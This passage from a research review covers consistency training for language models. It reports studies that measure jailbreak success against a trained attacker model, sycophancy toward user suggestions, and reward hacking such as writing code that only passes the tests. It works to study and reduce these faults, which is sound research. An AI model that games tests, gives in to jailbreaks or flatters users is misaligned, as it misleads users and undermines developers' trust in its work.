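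Han and colleagues added a harder test for jailbreaks, in which they trained a separate language model to attack each defended model and rewarded it for every success. Adversarial augmentation performs this search during training, but here it was used only for evaluation. The attacker practised on 15 harmful requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new ones. The paper gives conflicting averages for this test but clear results for individual models, which the table shows beside their scores on a mathematics test after the same training.

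| Model | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, offline | Attacks, on-policy | Maths, untrained | Maths, offline | Maths, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the two methods performed almost the same, with jailbreak success rates between 0% and 4.1%. The weakness of offline training on the two Qwen models appeared only against an attacker that adapted to the defence. On gpt-oss-20b, offline training blocked every attack, but this may be because the model could hardly answer anything after training. It could no longer solve most of the mathematics problems, and its score on a science test fell from 62.6% to 3.5%.

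On-policy training also lowered some test scores. Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 points on the mathematics test and 19.2 on the science test, and Qwen3-4B lost 15.9 on instruction following. The method takes more computation than offline training because the student has to write new responses at every step. The sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, while offline training took 2.5 hours, including the time to generate its data.

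### Suggestions that are right

The sycophancy experiments of Han and colleagues used only wrong suggestions, in both training and testing. The trained models still picked the suggested option slightly more often than they would have without the suggestion, so they had not simply learned to reject it. But the test can't show how the models respond when the user's suggestion is correct.

In practice, users' suggestions are often correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly on its own, and users' suggestions are correct 80% of the time. A model that ignored every suggestion would still score 60%, while one that always copied the user would score 80%. Yet a test containing only wrong suggestions would give the model that ignored them a perfect robustness score and the model that copied them the lowest possible score.

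Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this directly by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. The first two were output matching and activation matching. The third matches the model's attention, which controls how much each part of the text draws on the others. The fourth, rate matching, uses trial and error to make the model give the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

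All four methods reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the effect of correct ones about as much. On questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, it originally followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, it followed both far less often, and the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues had decided to count training as selective only if helpful influence fell by at most half as much as harmful influence. Averaged over several positions in the prompt, helpful influence fell by more than harmful influence in every case.

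The training target explains most of this. When a user suggests the right answer to a question the model gets wrong, the target is still the model's wrong answer. This was the case for 144 of the 239 correct suggestions in Gemma's training data. Gupta and colleagues tried making the output-matching targets depend on whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect instead of making it selective.

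Other ways of reducing sycophancy may have the same drawback. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that deferred less to users were also less willing to revise their answers when a reliable source contradicted them. The two tendencies correlated at 0.90 across open models. The study used prompt instructions and direct changes to activations, not consistency training, so the trade-off is not specific to one method.

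Gupta and colleagues also changed the position of the cue, which always came before the question in training. Every method removed 80% to 100% of the harmful influence when the cue stayed there, but activation matching and attention matching removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. For activation matching, this follows from the loss, which covers only the text after the cue and so never trained the model on the question and options when they come first. Output matching has no such restriction, but it also became less effective when the cue came after the options. Training on a cue in one position can therefore leave a model almost as vulnerable to the same cue elsewhere as it would be to an unseen manipulation.

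The effect was weaker on five other kinds of cue than on the trained cue, and Llama with output matching showed almost no transfer. Chua and colleagues had found much more transfer with GPT-3.5. They had varied the position of the suggestion and asked for written reasoning in half of the training examples, while Gupta and colleagues kept the cue in one place and asked only for a letter. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show which differences mattered.

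Rate matching seemed to transfer best, but on Gemma this was partly due to a bias towards answering D. After the training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that usually answers D will rarely follow a suggestion of A, B or C, so it can appear robust without having learned to judge the suggestion. This comes close to the trivial solution that Pres and colleagues warn about. When Gupta and colleagues shifted the original model's answers towards D to a similar degree, rate matching no longer did much better than output matching on new cues. Rate matching kept a clear lead on Llama.

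How the models process cues internally may partly explain the weak transfer. Earlier work had found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carries many kinds of cue to the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that, after training, resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. The training had weakened the influence of one cue, but other cues could still reach the answer through these heads.

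### Models that already have the fault

Perfect consistency training makes a model behave the same way with the cue as it already does without it. If a user's suggestion raises the rate of some fault from 5% to 40%, the training can bring it back to 5%. If the model already shows the fault 40% of the time on clean prompts, the training does not push that rate down, and it will teach the model to repeat the fault in new situations.

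In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied this with models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Their definition of consistency training is much broader than the one used so far. Of the seven methods they tested, only output matching and activation matching insert a cue. In the other five, the model chooses, compares, revises or grades its own responses and is then trained on the result, so findings about all seven don't necessarily apply to training on simulated interventions.

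The table covers the two cue-based methods, with 20 runs per entry. It shows the average change in the fault's frequency, in percentage points, and the number of runs in which that frequency fell.

| Fault | Matched outputs | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the tests | −48.5 (19 runs) | −55.2 (20 runs) |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.5 (19 runs) | −17.2 (19 runs) |
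| Reliance on a misleading word in restaurant reviews | −13.2 (14 runs) | +9.5 (6 runs) |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | +10.0 (7 runs) | +18.8 (2 runs) |

The same training reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy was statistically significant for activation matching but not for output matching, and neither method had a significant effect on the restaurant reviews. Training a model on its own responses does not explain most of the reduction in reward hacking. In a separate control that did this without cues or selection, reward hacking fell by only 7.1 points and sycophancy hardly changed.

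The studies in which consistency training reduced sycophancy started with different kinds of models, which may explain why these results seem to contradict them. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy. Africa and Mani began with models they had already made sycophantic, and they explain that these models' responses were often sycophantic even when the prompts were clean.

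It is hard to see how that explanation applies to Africa and Mani's published example, where the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and so contains no opinion to agree with. They also note that sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The models may therefore have approved of an answer the user hadn't given, and training would then have reinforced the habit. Africa and Mani don't test this.

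They suggest more generally that training for consistency would favour the more stable behaviour, whether or not it is desirable. Reward hacking took many forms in their models and may disappear when the prompt changes slightly, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works almost everywhere.

The danger looks smaller for ordinary assistants. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions that had not been trained as assistants, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in versions that had. Africa and Mani recommend addressing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

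Developers can also filter the responses the model learns to copy. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused when they were presented without the jailbreak, which prevented it from learning to comply consistently. This requires a way to identify good responses, so the method then involves some human judgement.

Another option is to give the teacher a better prompt than the student will face. Han and colleagues did this with safety facts, such as the advice that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The teacher saw the relevant fact and the student didn't, so training rewarded the student for raising the hazard unprompted. On new subjects, on-policy training did better than offline training in two of three models and about as well in the third. This training could teach the student behaviour that the original model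 showed only with the fact in its prompt, but not behaviour that the teacher failed to show even with the fact.
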